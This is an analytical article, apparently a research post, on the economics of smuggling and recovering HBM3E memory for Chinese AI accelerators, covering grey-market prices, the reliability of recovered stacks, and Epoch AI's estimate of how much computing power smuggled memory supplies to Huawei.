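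The legal risk is probably greater for the customer than it would be for Huawei. Huawei is on the US Entity List and has already lost most of what American sanctions could take away. Many of its customers are not on the list and still buy American technology. Nvidia supplied about 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to the research firm IDC. A company that the US listed for buying smuggled memory could lose lawful access to Nvidia's chips, and one with a large business abroad would have more to lose.

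The quality of recovered memory is harder to price. The manufacturer tested the stack before it left the factory, but that test doesn't cover later damage. Workshops remove the memory with heat, and heating it too much or too quickly can warp or crack a stack, 서 reports. If a damaged stack passes inspection and fails once it is in a new package, the logic dies and seven good stacks can be lost too. A dealer in smuggled goods is unlikely to pay for them. The customer, often an internet or cloud company, may not have the equipment to test the memory before handing it over.

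### Rivalry for Chinese-made stacks

Companies that want to avoid these risks have to wait for domestic HBM, which other designers besides Huawei are also trying to get. T-Head and Cambricon already have samples of CXMT's HBM3E, and Epoch AI names Baidu and Biren among the companies increasing production of their own AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028.

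Huawei may get less than that. IDC's figures for 2025 give Chinese designers combined shipments of about 1.65 million cards:

| Designer | Cards shipped in 2025 | Share of Chinese designers' total |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 49% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 16% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 7% |
| Others | about 340,000 | 21% |

If CXMT divided its HBM in proportion to these shipments, Huawei would get about half. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs from domestic memory in 2026 would then fall to roughly 170,000. Epoch AI's assumption of a higher share for Huawei is reasonable, since it estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power that Chinese designers produce. But counting computing power may overstate how much memory Huawei's rivals need.

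If CXMT's first stacks perform like HBM3, they would suit Cambricon's 690, which Guohai lists with HBM3, better than Huawei's 950DT. Cambricon might then be CXMT's easiest early customer, even though Huawei is a far larger buyer.

Orders from internet companies drive much of this competition. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, buys AI chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Iluvatar, in that order of size, according to Reuters reporting relayed by 华尔街见闻. In June, Iluvatar expected to deliver at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance during 2026. By September the order had grown to 100,000, and Iluvatar was handing over processors it had planned to use itself. ByteDance didn't respond to Reuters' request for comment.

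An order of 100,000 chips is nearly as many as Cambricon shipped in all of 2025. If each chip carried four HBM stacks, the order would need 400,000 stacks, about a quarter of what Epoch AI's model implies CXMT and XMC will make in 2026. ByteDance wants these chips mainly to run Doubao, which involves a lot of decoding. As long as HBM limits production, a larger order to one designer may draw memory away from another, leaving ByteDance with more Iluvatar chips and fewer from Huawei or Cambricon.

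Demand is unlikely to ease soon. At Huawei's September conference, its rotating chairman Wang Tao (汪涛) said China was processing about 500 trillion tokens a day and would reach on the order of a million trillion by 2030, 财经网 reports. Huawei sells the hardware, so his forecast deserves some scepticism, but Lockwood cites the company as saying that demand at home is already too high for it to expand fully abroad.

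## Why one stack can cost $4,000

The $4,000 price has little to do with what an HBM3E stack costs to make. A Chinese company that has logic dies but no memory can't sell them as accelerators, so it can spend on memory whatever the finished card will earn beyond its other costs. (A card is the packaged chip on a circuit board with its supporting parts, which is how customers usually buy it.) Economists call this derived demand, because the demand for the part comes from the demand for the product. The most the company can pay for each stack without losing money is

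$$\text{highest price per stack} = \frac{R - X}{n}$$

where $R$ is the price of the finished card, $X$ is the cost of everything in it except the HBM, and $n$ is the number of stacks.

Huawei's own prices allow a rough calculation. According to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), Huawei was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan, or $37,255, for the Ascend 950DT in September, while the Ascend 950PR sold for more than 80,000 yuan, about $11,900. The two cards have the same compute die, and the 950PR probably has no true HBM, so its price can stand in for $X$. With the four stacks that Epoch AI counts in a 950DT,

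$$\frac{37{,}255 - 11{,}922}{4} \approx 6{,}300$$

A buyer could therefore pay up to about $6,300 a stack. At the broker's price, four stacks cost $16,000, or 43 percent of the card's price, which leaves about $21,000 for everything else.

### How firm the limit is

Both card prices come from anonymous sources. The 950DT wasn't yet on sale, so Huawei had only indicated a price to customers, and terms varied by contract. The $4,000 stack price comes from one broker.

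The 950PR's price is also an imperfect measure of $X$. It includes Huawei's profit and 128 gigabytes of slower memory that the 950DT doesn't have. Ordinary computer memory cost about $27.50 a gigabyte in October, according to 권 (2026), in *[수출 1조달러 시대] 수출 42.7%가 반도체…AI가 끌고 가격이 밀었다*. If the 950PR's memory costs about the same, that memory is worth $3,500, and leaving it out raises the limit to about $7,200 a stack. But a card with HBM is harder to package, and Huawei may take a bigger profit on its better product, both of which would lower the limit.

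Failed packages lower the most Huawei could pay for a stack. If one package in five fails, the rate Epoch AI uses, Huawei would need five sets of stacks for every four working cards, and could pay up to about $5,100 a stack. If each failure also ruined everything else in the card, the limit would be about $4,500. These limits are probably more realistic than $6,300, and they leave little margin above a price of $4,000.

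The result depends most on the number of stacks. If the 950DT had eight instead of four, the limit would be under $3,200 a stack, and the card would lose money at $4,000. The older 910C, which does have eight, sold for more than 110,000 yuan (about $16,400) in September. Even if everything else in it were free, its maker could pay only about $2,050 a stack, so the broker's price makes sense only for memory that goes into the newest cards.

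The coming 960DT will probably need eight stacks too, which would cost $32,000. If the rest of the card cost as much as a 950PR, the customer would pay about $44,000. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000. The B300 has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, which is at the low end of the estimates for the 960DT. A Chinese company that can't buy a B300 might well pay $44,000 for a 960DT, although the B300 calculates much faster.

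A company with unsold logic dies might even pay more than the limit for a while. It has already paid for the dies, so selling finished cards at a small loss could be better than leaving the dies in a warehouse.

### Chinese accelerator prices in 2026

The limit depends on the price of the card, and Chinese accelerators became much more expensive during 2026. The table shows the prices Reuters heard from its sources, except the 950DT's earlier price, which is calculated from the increase.

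| Card | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 167,000 to 208,000 yuan in July | Over 250,000 yuan | 20 to 50% |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 yuan in January | Over 80,000 yuan | About a third |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 90,000 yuan in January | Over 110,000 yuan | About 22% |
| Cambricon 690 | Unknown | Unknown | 20 to 30% since July |

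MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised prices by similar amounts to Cambricon, according to the same sources. None of the four companies answered Reuters' questions. 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* reported that Cambricon later told a Chinese newspaper that it hadn't announced any price rise, that investors shouldn't believe market rumours and that it couldn't predict how its prices would move. In that statement, Cambricon didn't quite deny having quoted customers higher prices.

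Reuters' sources blamed the price increases on the cost of HBM. The 950DT's price rose by $6,200 to $12,400 in two months, enough to cover an extra $1,600 to $3,100 for each of its four stacks. The limit is therefore somewhat circular, because higher card prices let companies pay more for memory, which pushes card prices up again until customers refuse to pay. If the 950DT sold for the $20,000 that Epoch AI had thought reasonable, the limit would be only about $2,000 a stack, with the 950PR at its September price. At the 950DT's July prices, it would be between $3,200 and $4,800. The broker's $4,000 is thus much easier to believe after the increases, but it depends on customers buying at the new price.

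HBM costs can't explain all the increases. The 950PR's price rose by a third even though the card probably contains no HBM, and the 910C's rose by more than a fifth even though Huawei bought most of that chip's memory before the export ban. The rising price of ordinary memory could explain the 950PR's increase. For the 910C, it seems more likely that Huawei could charge more because customers had few alternatives.

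Higher prices haven't made up for chip shortages at every company. Cambricon's latest sales were below expectations as its chip supply tightened, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

### What lawful buyers pay

A large customer outside China pays a few hundred dollars for an HBM3E stack. 董's *三星HBM4报价为HBM3E三倍，押注AI算力军备竞赛重塑定价权* cites the South Korean newspaper Maeil Business, which put the price at about $1.50 per gigabit, or $12 a gigabyte, in October 2026. 东方财富网's *HBM现货价格飙至长协五倍* (2026) gives a contract price of 500,000 to 700,000 won (about $370 to $510) for a 36-gigabyte stack, or $10 to $14 a gigabyte.

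Fubon Research estimates a higher price of $17 to $18 a gigabyte, according to a August report by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. Both estimates could be right, because different customers pay different prices. For the newer HBM4, the investment bank Cantor heard that SK hynix was charging Nvidia $32 a gigabyte, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40 (박, 2026, *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*).

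Manufacturers sell most HBM under annual contracts that fix the amount and the price. Buyers without a contract have to use the spot market, where prices are for immediate delivery. The research firm MegaGrid Supply put the spot price of a 36-gigabyte HBM3E stack at $2,100 in late August, 东方财富网 reports.

| Price of HBM3E | Per gigabyte | 24 GB stack | 36 GB stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract price reported by 董 | $12 | $288 | $432 |
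| Fubon's estimate of the contract price | $17 to $18 | $408 to $432 | $612 to $648 |
| Spot market, late August | $58 | About $1,400 | $2,100 |
| Shenzhen broker, early November | $167 or $111 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The spot price given for the smaller stack assumes that it costs the same per gigabyte as the larger one, but the actual price may be a little higher. TrendForce forecasts that eight-layer stacks will cost 10 to 20 percent more per gigabyte than twelve-layer ones in 2027, because the cost of the base die is spread over less memory (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*).

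The broker's price of $4,000 is about 14 times what a 24-gigabyte stack costs at the contract price of $12 a gigabyte, and about 9 times what a 36-gigabyte stack costs. It works out to more than $110 a gigabyte for either size, far above the $15 that Epoch AI used to value smuggled HBM, a figure it called very conservative.

Reuters' sources said in September that HBM on China's grey market typically cost several times what buyers elsewhere paid. This is some independent support for a large premium, but it doesn't confirm the $4,000 figure, because the sources didn't name a price or an HBM generation.

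### The shortage and the ban

Memory is in short supply worldwide, and the United States doesn't let Chinese buyers have the best of it.

The shortage comes from a surge in spending on AI. Kwon reports that the nine largest technology companies are on course to invest $957 billion in AI in 2026, up from $465 billion in 2025. AI data centres need both HBM and ordinary DRAM, which compete for the same production capacity. The contract price of a common one-gigabyte DDR4 chip for PCs rose from $1.65 in April 2025 to $27.50 in October 2026.

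The move to HBM4 has tightened supply further because its yields are still lower than HBM3E's, so manufacturers use more DRAM for every good stack. Between May and July 2026, South Korea's exports of DRAM for AI chips fell 13 percent in units while their average price rose 37 percent, according to 东方财富网. Part of the price increase reflects the growing share of HBM4, which sells for about twice as much as HBM3E.

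HBM3E contract prices hardly reflect any of this, because the makers agreed on them a year ahead. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) says the annual contract system stopped HBM prices from keeping up with the market. As a result, a gigabyte of HBM3E cost less than half as much under contract in October as a gigabyte of DDR4, even though HBM3E is much harder to make.

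The spot price is therefore a better guide to what HBM3E is worth to a lawful buyer who needs more of it, though few stacks sell at that price. Samsung has reportedly committed about 70 percent of its memory capacity through 2031 to long-term agreements with customers such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, and even these customers don't get everything they contracted for.

The spot price of a 36-gigabyte stack is nearly five times the contract price, and the Shenzhen price is a little less than twice the spot price. The gap between contract and spot exists without smuggling, so it is a reasonable measure of the shortage. The export ban accounts for much of the $1,900 gap between the spot and Shenzhen prices, which has to cover the dealers' costs, breakage, risk and profit. For a 24-gigabyte stack, the Shenzhen price is nearly three times the spot price, a gap of about $2,600. The broker's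 stack could have been either size, so the ban could account for about half to 70 percent of the premium over the contract price.

These proportions are rough for another reason. Two months passed between the spot price and the broker's quotation, and memory prices were moving fast.

The Shenzhen price history suggests that the shortage matters a great deal. According to the broker, an HBM3E stack sold there for several hundred dollars in late 2025, when the ban had been in force for almost a year. That was not far above the contract price, so the ban alone didn't raise the price anywhere near $4,000. But the ban's effect was probably weaker then, because Chinese companies still had a large part of their stockpile. As the stockpile ran down, they had to compete for new memory just as it became scarce everywhere.

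Contract prices changed much less over the same period than prices in Shenzhen, which rose at least fourfold. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Plan ~20% HBM3E Price Hike for 2026* (2025) relayed a report that Samsung and SK hynix had raised their HBM3E prices for 2026 by nearly 20 percent, although Counterpoint recorded a fall.

How much the ban adds to the price also depends on what Chinese companies would have paid without it. Huawei buys so much memory that it would surely have signed long-term contracts. If it could have bought HBM3E at $432 a stack, the ban costs it about $3,600 on every 36-gigabyte stack it buys through smugglers, rather than $1,900. A small Chinese designer with no contract would have had to pay the spot price anyway. But if Chinese companies could buy freely, their demand would push up prices, so $3,600 is probably too high an estimate for Huawei.

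### Why discarding a processor makes sense

The trade described in November destroys a working processor, and often the memory too. It can still be profitable, since a surviving stack sells for so much. Let $C$ be the full cost per stack shipped, including the memory, its share of the throwaway processor, packaging, transport and labour. Let $P$ be the selling price and $s$ the share of stacks that survive. On average, each stack shipped brings in $s \times P$, so the trade pays when

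$$s > \frac{C}{P}$$

Suppose $C$ is $2,500. This number is invented, and the real cost could be much higher or lower. At a price of $4,000, the dealer makes a profit if more than 62.5 percent of the stacks survive. The average profit per stack shipped is $700 if 80 percent survive, but the dealer loses an average of $100 per stack if only 60 percent do.

| Selling price | Share that must survive if $C$ is $2,500 |
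|---|---|
| $4,000 | 62.5% |
| $3,500 | 71% |
| $3,000 | 83% |
| $2,500 | 100% |

In this example, if the price fell by a quarter, five in six stacks would have to survive. At the late 2025 price of several hundred dollars, no survival rate would have been high enough, although the memory itself may also have cost less then.

$C$ includes the cost of the processor. At a price of $4,000 per stack, each $100 the processor adds to the cost per stack raises the required survival rate by 2.5 percentage points, so a cheap processor raises it only slightly. If nobody in China wants the processor, the dealer loses nothing more by throwing it away there.

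It makes sense to attach the memory to a processor with almost no value of its own, because removing it from an accelerator with a good processor would lose money. Nvidia's B300 has eight stacks, which would sell for $32,000 at $4,000 each if all of them survived. The complete accelerator costs about $40,000 outside China and would presumably sell for more inside it. Taking a B300 apart could be profitable only if each stack sold for more than $5,000.

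### What could bring the premium down

The world shortage will probably last through 2027. 박 reports that TrendForce expects it to, and 观察者网 reports that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in June that supply would stay tight beyond 2027. An industry source told 권 that new factories won't add much supply until late 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest. In late October, Samsung said it had already sold all the HBM it will make in 2027 and that customers were still asking for more (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속"*).

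However, South Korea's average export price for HBM fell by 3.6 percent in August after climbing from March to July. 서울신문's *HBM 수출단가, 5개월 만에 내렸다* (2026) mentions growing supply as one interpretation. One month's change is weak evidence, particularly because the average depends on which HBM generations manufacturers ship.

The premium could also shrink because lawful buyers start paying more, which would not make the memory any cheaper for Chinese buyers. TrendForce forecasts that the average HBM price will rise from $1.74 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.84 in 2027 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*). Much of that increase comes from the shift to HBM4, but TrendForce also expects the price of HBM3E to rise, to between $2.30 and $2.50 per gigabit. A 36-gigabyte stack would then cost $660 to $720 under contract, and $4,000 would be about six times the lawful price instead of nine.

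More HBM3E from CXMT would help Chinese AI chipmakers, if CXMT can raise its yields. But the grey-market price would fall only once Chinese factories could supply most of the companies now bidding. If CXMT sold its stacks cheaply but had too few, companies that missed out would still bid for smuggled ones, much as buyers without contracts already pay $2,100 on the spot market elsewhere.

Cards without HBM already limit the price of a stack to some extent. Matching one 950DT's bandwidth takes two and a half 950PRs, which cost 200,000 yuan at September's prices, compared with 250,000 yuan for the 950DT. If the extra servers, electricity and networking cost less than 50,000 yuan, a company that cared only about bandwidth would choose the 950PRs. If competition forced the 950DT's price down to 200,000 yuan, the most anyone could pay for a stack would fall from $6,300 to about $4,500, before allowing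 for failed packages. Epoch AI sees no plan in Huawei's roadmap through 2029 to extend the use of slower memory, though it thinks a severe enough shortage could change that.

Designers can also put less HBM in each chip. 박 reports that Cantor heard Nvidia was favouring eight-layer stacks over twelve-layer ones so that it could still ship about 15 million GPUs. If Chinese designers did the same, each stack would need fewer DRAM dies, but the price of a stack might not fall by much because customers would still need the same number of stacks per card.

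Lawful sales of Nvidia's accelerators to China would lower the price customers there are willing to pay for an Ascend, and therefore the price Huawei's customers can pay for memory. TrendForce's December 2025 report followed news that Washington had approved H200 sales, but nine months later Reuters still described Chinese chipmakers as benefiting from the restrictions on Nvidia's most advanced products.

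Competition among smugglers could also lower the price, since each new dealer brings in more memory. Stricter enforcement would raise dealers' costs and reduce the number of stacks that reach China, so the remaining dealers could charge more, though the price of the finished card would limit how much.

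## What a recovered stack is worth beside a new one

At $4,000, a recovered stack costs about nine times what a lawful buyer pays under contract for a new 36-gigabyte one, and it is probably a worse product. Removing a stack from its package can damage the stack, and some of the damage may not appear until it has spent months in an accelerator. How much this risk lowers a recovered stack's value depends on how often the damage occurs, and nobody has published a figure for that.

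### Why a stack is fragile

The DRAM dies in a stack are 30 to 50 micrometres thick, thinner than most human hairs, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*. Until recently the industry standard limited a whole stack to 720 micrometres, so a 36-gigabyte HBM3E stack must fit twelve of these dies and a base die within that height. Thousands of vertical connections run through the silicon, and tiny metal bumps join each die to the next.

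The materials in a stack expand by different amounts when they get hot, and because they are bonded together, they pull against one another. *Defect Analysis and Built-In-Self-Test for Chiplet Interconnects* (Bhoumik, Bailey and Chakrabarty, 2025) lists this mismatch and warping among the problems that misalign connections in another kind of chip package. It adds that such packages are under severe stress in use as well as in the factory.

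A factory heats every stack when it builds it and attaches it to a processor. Recovery heats the stack again, in a workshop that probably has less control over the process. Stan and 서 both mention warping and cracking. A warped stack no longer lies flat, so some of its connections may not meet those of the new package. A crack can cut off part of a die.

A connection can also weaken without breaking. The stack then works at first, but its parts expand when the accelerator heats up under load and contract when it cools, which can eventually break the connection. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Leads The Way To Defect-Free Bumps* describes a similar problem in new chips, where bumps of uneven height lead to fatigue, and defects missed at the factory later degrade signals and power delivery. A removed and reattached stack seems more likely to have such defects, but there are no published measurements.

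### How often HBM fails in normal use

HBM can develop errors even when nobody has tampered with it. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall*, tracked more than 60,000 HBM2 stacks in 19 data centres for just over two years. In 229 of them, about 0.4 percent, errors needed immediate action to prevent a crash. Another kind of error, which the system could correct, affected 808.

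*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with ByteDance's and found about 500 times as many errors per device in HBM2 as in ordinary DDR4 memory. But that average is a poor guide to a typical stack, because all 466 million correctable errors came from the 808 stacks, and more than 98 percent of stacks had no recorded errors.

HBM3 does better, partly because it corrects many errors inside the stack. Ko and colleagues note that when Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, uncorrectable HBM3 errors interrupted the job 72 times in 54 days. That is about one interruption for every 230 accelerators, but each one stopped the whole job, so training halted every 18 hours on average.

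If each of the eight stacks in an Ascend 960 chip failed as often as one of the five in an H100, memory failures would stop a training job on all 4,096 chips of a full Ascend 960 system about every 45 hours. If recovered stacks failed ten times as often (an invented figure), the job would stop about every four and a half hours. A company that runs a chatbot can send its users to other chips when one fails, so recovered memory is probably worth more for decode than for training.

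The operator also can't replace a bad stack the way it would an ordinary memory module. Phoronix's *Linux 6.9 Adding AMD MI300 Row Retirement Support For Problematic HBM Memory* quotes AMD engineers on this limitation and describes their workaround, which takes only the faulty rows out of use. The accelerator therefore loses only a little capacity if the damage is minor, but serious damage can make it unusable. Huawei's customers face the same kind of problem. The company's support document *HBM Bit ECC Fault* traces an Ascend processor fault to multi-bit HBM errors.

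Undetected errors could be worse than crashes. Some bits in a number set its scale, and flipping one of them can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in Llama-3.1-8B and gave it a multiple-choice test. Its accuracy fell noticeably when one bit in ten billion was wrong. At one in a billion (about 130 wrong bits in all its weights), it did no better than guessing.

### Whether recovery works at all

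SemiAnalysis alleged that Faraday's packages were a way of getting memory into China. Patel and colleagues wrote there that Chinese companies could recover the memory, but they gave no test results, and their account of how easily it came off was opinion rather than observation. Faraday's president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times in 2025 that it was "impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering", as TechRadar reports. The Information's sources now describe Shenzhen workshops recovering HBM by desoldering, contrary to Wang's claim.

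Wang had an interest in denying that recovery works, because the allegation against his company fails if the memory can't be reused. The dealers have an interest too, since they sell the results. But Wang made a much stronger claim than they did. A single working recovered stack would prove him wrong, whereas The Information's sources accept that many stacks break. Dealers would also have little reason to keep paying for memory and packaging if none of the stacks worked, so recovery probably works some of the time.

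Wang may still have been right about ordinary packages, which engineers design to stay together for years, unlike packages whose makers want the memory to come off. He may also have meant that recovery had no chance of being profitable. That would have been reasonable in early 2025, when an HBM3E stack sold for much less in China and the dealer would have needed nearly all the stacks to survive removal.

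A teardown of a recent Huawei accelerator could help settle the question. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* examines Micron's twelve-layer HBM3E using X-rays, electron microscopes and cross-sections. Similar work on an Ascend might find signs that its memory had been attached before. Finding South Korean HBM3E alone wouldn't be enough, because smugglers could have brought it in as loose stacks.

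The memory makers' records could also help. The head of a yield-management software company says in Semiconductor Engineering that engineers can trace every die in a stack back to its wafer and test history. If investigators could identify a stack, its manufacturer could presumably tell them who bought it.

But a teardown would show only that recovery had worked at least once. Valuing recovered stacks would require test data from a large batch, including how many still worked after a year in service.

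### What one bad stack costs

An accelerator needs all of its stacks. If each of $n$ stacks works with probability $q$, and they fail independently, then before any other losses

$$\text{share of packages that work} = q^n$$

With $q$ at 0.95, 81 percent of packages with four stacks work, but only 66 percent of those with eight. This affects what a company can afford to pay, because a failed package brings in no money. If the company can't save anything from it, the earlier limit on the price of a stack becomes

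$$\text{highest price per stack} = \frac{R \times q^n - X}{n}$$

where $R$ is again the price of the finished card and $X$ the cost of everything in it except the HBM. The last column of the table uses the September prices for Huawei's 950DT and 950PR and assumes four stacks.

| Stacks that work | Packages that work, four stacks | Packages that work, eight stacks | Highest price per stack for a 950DT |
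|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 92% | About $6,000 |
| 98% | 92% | 85% | About $5,600 |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | About $4,600 |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | About $3,100 |
| 80% | 41% | 17% | About $800 |

At $4,000 a stack, the company breaks even only if about 93 percent of the stacks it buys work. If another fifth of packages fail for unrelated reasons, which is Epoch AI's assumption for older Ascends, it needs more than 98 percent. (Stacks that break in the workshop don't count here, because the dealer bears that loss.)

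That is a high standard for memory removed from another package. Either the recovered stacks that reach buyers are nearly as good as new, or some buyers are losing money, or the $4,000 the broker quoted was for something better than a typical recovered stack. The card prices are too uncertain to rule out any of these.

Packaging wastes good parts even when the memory is new. *TSMC's HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say* (Patterson, 2026) quotes Counterpoint's Neil Shah on the "yield risk" and "high scrap costs" of TSMC's method of joining HBM to processors. TSMC has far more experience with this kind of packaging than any company in China.

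The formula overestimates how many packages fail if bad stacks come in batches. If one careless workshop produced all the bad stacks, and the packaging company kept that workshop's stacks together, the same number of bad stacks would spoil fewer packages. A company could also try to recover the good stacks from a failed package, but it would have to heat them yet again.

### What testing can and cannot catch

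Testing each stack before assembly is the obvious way to avoid these losses. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips built from several dies, simulated a processor with 16 dies side by side. When the dies were poorly tested, many of the finished processors failed, wasting the good dies in them. More thorough testing costs more, but with $4,000 stacks a fairly expensive test would pay for itself.

Memory makers can test a stack at several stages. IEEE's *The Impact of Hybrid Bonding on Testing 3D-Stacked Dies* lists tests before, during and after bonding, followed by a final test. A buyer of a recovered stack can test it only in its finished form and can't replace a weak die inside it.

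The buyer also needs good test equipment. Electronic Design's *When AI Meets HBM*, an article by a maker of such equipment, explains that at several gigabits per second every millimetre of metal in the tester affects the signal. A small dip in voltage can make a good stack fail the test or hide a real defect. A workshop might be able to check that a stack responds, but it is much harder to check that each of the 1,024 data connections runs at the 7.8 gigabits per second a 950DT needs.

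With the right equipment, a buyer can find dead connections, faulty cells and stacks that are too slow. The test results can also help the buyer find a use for an imperfect stack. *DT-MATCH* (2026), a paper on matching dies before assembly, points out that a part with defects may still be usable, depending on its spare capacity and the parts it joins. Huawei already sells versions of its chips with less memory, so a stack with minor faults might be good enough for one of those.

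Faults that haven't caused an error yet are harder to find. As Wu and colleagues explain, a memory cell stuck at 1 reads correctly whenever the stored value is 1. A tester can expose that fault by writing a 0, but no similar test will reveal that a connection will crack next month.

A stack's record of small errors doesn't help much either. Wu and colleagues found no clear link between the rate of correctable errors and the arrival of serious ones. *Cordial*, by Gu, Gu and colleagues, covers more than 80,000 stacks in computers that train AI models. Serious errors appeared in 421 of them, and in 246 of those (58 percent) they came without warning. Neither group studied recovered memory, which might well fail in other ways. Both groups included Huawei employees, so Huawei probably knows more about how HBM fails than most of the customers it has asked to find their own HBM.

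Ko and colleagues say that the error correction inside HBM3 can fix many faults in the memory cells, but that faults in the vertical connections and bumps can still reach the processor. Recovery probably strains those connections and bumps the most.

Better error correction could eventually make imperfect stacks more valuable. *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier* (Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving all error correction from the stack to the memory controller, the circuit that manages the processor's access to memory. In the paper's evaluation, the system kept 78 percent of its throughput with one bit in a thousand wrong, and at least 94 percent of its accuracy on two standard tests. Ko and colleagues propose a different method that limits how far a wrong bit can change a number. But a chip designer would have to build either method into the memory controller, so neither would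 help with accelerators that Huawei has already designed.

### Recovered, Chinese and lawfully bought stacks

The export rules keep new South Korean HBM3E from Chinese accelerator makers, but the table includes it to show what a buyer of recovered memory gives up.

| | Recovered South Korean HBM3E | New CXMT HBM3E | New South Korean HBM3E, bought lawfully abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to about 1,230 GB/s if undamaged | Possibly closer to HBM3's 819 GB/s | Up to about 1,230 GB/s |
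| Reliability | Unknown, probably worse than new | Almost no record in service | Good, though worse than ordinary memory |
| Warranty | Probably none | Presumably from CXMT | From the manufacturer |
| Uniformity | May mix makers, sizes and histories | Two versions so far | High |
| Supply | Depends on dealers and enforcement | Small but growing | Under contract, mostly sold in advance |
| Legal risk | High for firms that rely on US technology | Low unless Washington lists CXMT | Low |

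The recovered stack's main advantage over CXMT's is speed, but a fairly small difference in reliability would cancel it. If CXMT's memory runs at HBM3 speed, a 950DT with four CXMT stacks has 18 percent less bandwidth than the chip's design calls for. For decode, that reduces a company's output about as much as losing 18 percent of its packages. Recovered stacks would cause the same loss if they were about 5 percentage points less likely to work than CXMT's, or 2.5 points with eight stacks per chip.

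This comparison assumes that the two stacks cost the same, and nobody has reported CXMT's price.

Uniformity matters because the stacks in a package usually run at the same speed, so one slow stack slows the rest. A dealer's consignment could mix memory from both South Korean companies, in two capacities, removed by workshops of varying skill, and the packaging company would have to sort it before use. CXMT's output may also vary a good deal while its yields are low, but a customer can report problems to the factory and expect the next batch to improve.

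TechInsights reported in November 2026 that SK hynix had sold out of HBM through 2029, so even lawful buyers may have to wait if they have no contract. Recovered memory is particularly risky to plan around, because an accelerator maker commits to a design long before it needs the parts, and a dealer can leave the business at any time, as one of the smugglers in The Information's report already plans to do.

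A company that can get enough CXMT stacks therefore has good reasons to accept their lower speed. Few companies can get enough yet, and for the others even a stack of doubtful quality is worth a lot of money if it lets them finish an accelerator.

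## How much the route adds to China's AI hardware

Epoch AI estimated before the November reports that memory smuggled in 2026 accounts for about 5 percent of the computing power Huawei will produce this year. This is the only published estimate, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative.

### Epoch AI's model of 2026

Epoch AI works out how many chips each source of memory can support and adds up their computing power in H100-equivalents. An Ascend 950 counts as about half of an Nvidia H100, which does 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second. Epoch's total implies that a 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100.

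| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably similar to LPDDR | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | 43% |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 339,000 | 39% |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 | 14% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 100% (rounded) |

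The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. That gives some support to the model as a whole but very little to its smallest part, the smuggled supply, because the total would still be 1.42 million if smugglers supplied nothing.

The last row also leaves out the effect of memory smuggled in 2025, which left more of the stockpile for 2026. In the model, about 150,000 of the 910Cs could be made only because of that saved memory. If they are included, smuggling over the two years supports 230,000 of the chips made in 2026 and 18 percent of the total computing power of that year's chips.

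The 80,000 chips have only a 5 percent share, but they matter more than that for decode because their memory is fast. They account for about 8 percent of the bandwidth in Huawei's 2026 output and a quarter of all 950DTs. CXMT's late start will probably mean that Huawei makes fewer 950DTs with Chinese memory, which would raise the share made with smuggled memory.

The smuggled memory barely changes Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is 3.8 percent of that total, and without the HBM smuggled in 2026 it would be about 3.65 percent. Huawei's share is somewhat higher for memory bandwidth, at 5 to 6 percent of Nvidia's total by the model's figures. Both comparisons use specifications on paper, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the real gap.

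### How Epoch AI estimated the smuggling

Epoch AI based its estimate on the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, the two companies in the alleged Taiwanese scheme. It treated any revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled HBM and divided it by $15 a gigabyte to get a quantity. It assumed that 80 percent of the memory went to Huawei, in line with Huawei's share of the computing power that Chinese designers produce. It then calculated how many 950DTs the 2026 portion could supply, at 96 gigabytes each.

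Running the calculation backwards shows how much revenue the estimate needs. If a fifth of the packages fail, the smuggled memory comes to

$$\frac{80{,}000 \times 96\ \text{GB}}{0.8 \times 0.8} = 12\ \text{million GB}$$

where one 0.8 is the packaging yield and the other is Huawei's share. At $15 a gigabyte, that is $180 million of unexplained revenue in 2026. The same arithmetic gives about $450 million for 2025.

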